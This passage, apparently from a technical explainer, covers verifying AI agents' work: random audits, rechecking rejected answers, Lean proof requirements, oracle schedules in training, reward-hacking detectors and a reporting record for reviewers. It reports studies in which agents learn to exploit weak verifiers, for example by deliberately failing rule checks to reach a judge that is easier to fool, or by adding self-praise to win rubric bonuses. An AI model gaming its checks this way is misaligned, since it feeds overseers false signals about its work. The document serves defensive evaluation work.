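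If an agent can get its work a high score, that work never goes through the strong check. Suppose the agent learns an exploit, and 100 of the 588 wrong patches that used to score low now score above the upper threshold. The system then accepts 350 patches, 105 of them wrong. The maintainer still reviews the same 150 patches and sees no sign of the exploit. The only visible change is a rise in the acceptance rate from 25% to 35%, which looks like an improvement in the agent.

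Random audits of accepted outputs can reveal the exploit. Auditing 5% of the 350 acceptances takes 17 or 18 extra reviews and finds about five of the 105 wrong patches. The chance of missing all 105 is less than 1%. Before the exploit, when only five accepted patches were wrong, the same audit rate would have found at least one only 23% of the time.

If audits cover a share q of acceptances, an exploit has to succeed about 3/q times before the chance of catching it reaches 95%. With 5% of acceptances audited, that is about 60 times. Audits therefore work well against an exploit that an agent repeats, but poorly against a single irreversible action, so irreversible actions need a strong check every time.

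The system should randomly select outputs for audit after the agent has finished, in a way the agent can't predict or influence. The strong verifier also needs evidence not written by the agent, because the audits won't catch an exploit that fools both verifiers.

It is better to respond to an exploit by repairing the cheap verifier and rechecking earlier acceptances that resemble the exploit than by raising the threshold. If exploits score higher than honest work, a higher threshold sends the honest work to the strong verifier before the exploits. The algorithm may then meet its target only by sending nearly everything to the strong verifier.

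Audits also provide new labels for remeasuring the verifier. Auditing 5% of 250 accepted patches a day produces an average of 12.5 labels. If every audited patch is correct, 300 labels are enough to show that at most about 1% of accepted patches are wrong, and collecting them takes 24 days.

### Rechecking only rejections

Rules that compare mathematical answers rarely accept a wrong one but reject many correct ones, so it makes sense to recheck only their rejections. *TinyV* (2025) does this during training with a small language model. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. Huang and colleagues also rechecked a rule's rejections with a model, which raised scores by 2.3 points and made training take 25.7% longer. On a dataset where the rule recognised only 47% of correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points.

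A second check that reviews only the first check's rejections can recover correct answers, but it can also accept wrong ones, and it can't remove wrong answers the first check has already accepted. Suppose a rule accepts 86% of correct answers and 0.1% of wrong ones, and a model then reviews the rejections, accepting 86% of the correct ones and 2% of the wrong ones. Together they accept 98% of correct answers and 2.1% of wrong ones. J, the difference between these two rates, rises from 0.86 to 0.96, which is good for training. But if an agent is right on 1% of its attempts and retries until one passes, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 90% to 32%.

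An agent in training can also learn to fail the rule-based check on purpose so that its work goes to a model that is easier to fool. This happened with the fine-tuned verifier that Huang and colleagues used for the same job. According to Gupta and Joshi, *TinyV*'s false-acceptance rate is unreported, so nobody can tell how easily an agent could fool it.

### Requiring a proof

When nobody has the correct answers, a builder can reward the answer that most of the agent's attempts agree on. This check takes little compute, but it also rewards a mistake if most attempts share it. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds a proof requirement. The agent makes eight attempts at a problem, and a separate system tries to prove in Lean that the most common answer is correct. If it succeeds, the attempts with that answer earn a reward. This takes one proof attempt per problem, however many different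 answers the agent gives.

A failed proof doesn't show that the answer is wrong, so the system needs a fallback. Suppose five attempts produce the answer 12, two produce 15, one produces 9, and no proof of 12 succeeds. The fallback gives each 15 a reward of about 0.11, the 9 a reward of −0.20, and each 12 almost zero. This keeps some training signal without rewarding the unproven majority, but two attempts agreeing on 15 is very weak evidence that 15 is right.

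The proof requirement is also less strict than it sounds, because a model has to translate each problem into Lean. Of the answers the system accepted, 84.5% were correct, compared with 75.9% for an LLM judge. The system accepted 88.0% of correct answers, while the judge accepted 96.1%. The system therefore accepted about half as many wrong answers as the judge.

Across three models and nine benchmarks, the method averaged 37.0%, the same as training on known answers. Majority voting averaged 35.0% and the LLM judge 35.5%. But another result casts doubt on these small differences. Chen and colleagues also tested a version that rewards the majority answer whether or not the proof succeeds. By the paper's definitions, this is the same reward as majority voting, yet its average was up to 7.3 points lower on one of the models. Either the two setups differed in some unreported way or results vary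 a lot between runs.

The method also can't prove an answer correct when only a minority of attempts reach it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi report, the majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of questions from a harder competition.

### An oracle for some of the training

In training, occasional audits may not remove an agent's incentive to cheat. If an exploit always passes the weaker verifier and audits correct 10% of rewards, an agent using the exploit still gets 90% of the maximum reward on average. An honest agent that is right less than 90% of the time gets less.

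Egashira and colleagues planted errors in the verifier for their arithmetic experiments and tested replacing it with an oracle on some training steps. On those steps, the oracle checked all 256 outputs. Using it on one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, so the model eventually learned the task. When the errors caused a collapse, the same schedule only slowed it. Preventing the collapse required the oracle on every second step.

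Even then, the model usually kept producing the trigger that the faulty verifier rewarded, but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. Once every output contained the trigger, the faulty verifier gave them all the same reward, so only the steps scored by the oracle affected learning. The faulty verifier's false-acceptance rate was then close to 100%, so a builder could use the trained model but could not use that verifier to filter its outputs.

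These schedules come from one simple task, so 10% and 50% are not general recommendations. Choosing where to use the oracle may also help. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of training without reference answers. In that study, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random. Random checks are still necessary for finding exploits that nobody expects.

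### Watching for reward hacking

The most direct warning is a trusted score that stalls or falls while the training reward keeps rising. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tracked both in the training runs they built for *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One LLM judge gave each answer a trusted score, and a second added a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The agent, Qwen3-4B, trained on the total. It learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It found the bonus sooner when answers with the feature also tended to be good.

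The exploit lowered performance on the medical benchmark HealthBench. The model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. Its scores on general benchmarks sometimes hardly changed, so the trusted score should measure the task the agent is training on.

When no trusted score is available, a builder can look for hacking in the training logs. Wang and colleagues built a detection agent that receives the prompts, rubrics, outputs and total scores, but not the clean scores. It compares outputs from early and late in training, proposes a possible shortcut, counts how often it occurs, and narrows down when it began. They compared this agent with a simpler monitor that examined training steps in isolation.

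| Task and rewarded feature | Hacking began | Detection agent | Simpler monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Medical, certain words | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| Medical, tone | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 | 454 | Missed |

The detection agent was clearly better, though its 82-step delay in the format run could waste a lot of training. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms. Each run also had only one planted bias, which is probably easier to find than the mix of biases in a real judge.

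In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) also found that comparison helps. On 517 recorded coding runs, GPT-5.2's detection rate was 63% when it compared runs and 45% when it judged each one alone. Gupta and Joshi describe these figures as F1 scores, which account for both missed hacks and false alarms, so 63% may not be the share of hacks it caught. On "semantic" hacks, they report scores of only 0 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lack of a flag from a detector is therefore weak evidence that a run is clean, and detectors can't replace audits.

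### A record for the reviewer

Someone who has to approve a verifier needs to know more than its average accuracy. Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for research on training with imperfect verifiers. Researchers would report the verifier's exact version and settings, both error rates on the agent's own outputs at the start and end of training, the rate of invalid responses, and the results of attack tests if the verifier is a model. They would also report an oracle's score alongside the training reward, results from several runs, and a comparison with random rewards, since some models improve even when trained on random rewards.

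A verifier in use also needs entries for its thresholds, strong check and audits. For the login patches, a short record might look like this, with invented figures where the example above gives none:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Test suite 14 and judge prompt 6; reads the code but not the agent's summary; no verdict on 0.5% of patches |
| Errors before strong checks | Accepts 5 of 700 wrong patches (95% interval 0.3% to 1.7%); rejects 12 of 300 correct ones (2.3% to 6.9%) |
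| Labels | Maintainer's verdicts on one patch from each of 1,000 tasks, from the current agent |
| Attacks | Attacker could read the judge's prompt; three attempts on each of 200 wrong patches; 4 attempts passed, on 3 patches |
| Strong check | Maintainer reviews the middle 15% and every change to password storage; a second maintainer disagreed on 4 of 100 |
| Audits | Random 5% of acceptances and 1% of rejections; any exploit found stops automatic acceptance until someone repairs the verifier |
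| Use in training | Not approved, because nobody has tested it in a training run |
| Expiry | New agent model, new type of task, or any change to the tests, judge or prompt |

The reviewer should also ask for the individual verdicts and labels, which the protocol recommends releasing. With those, the reviewer can recalculate the error rates for the tasks that matter most and read the five wrong patches that the verifier accepted.
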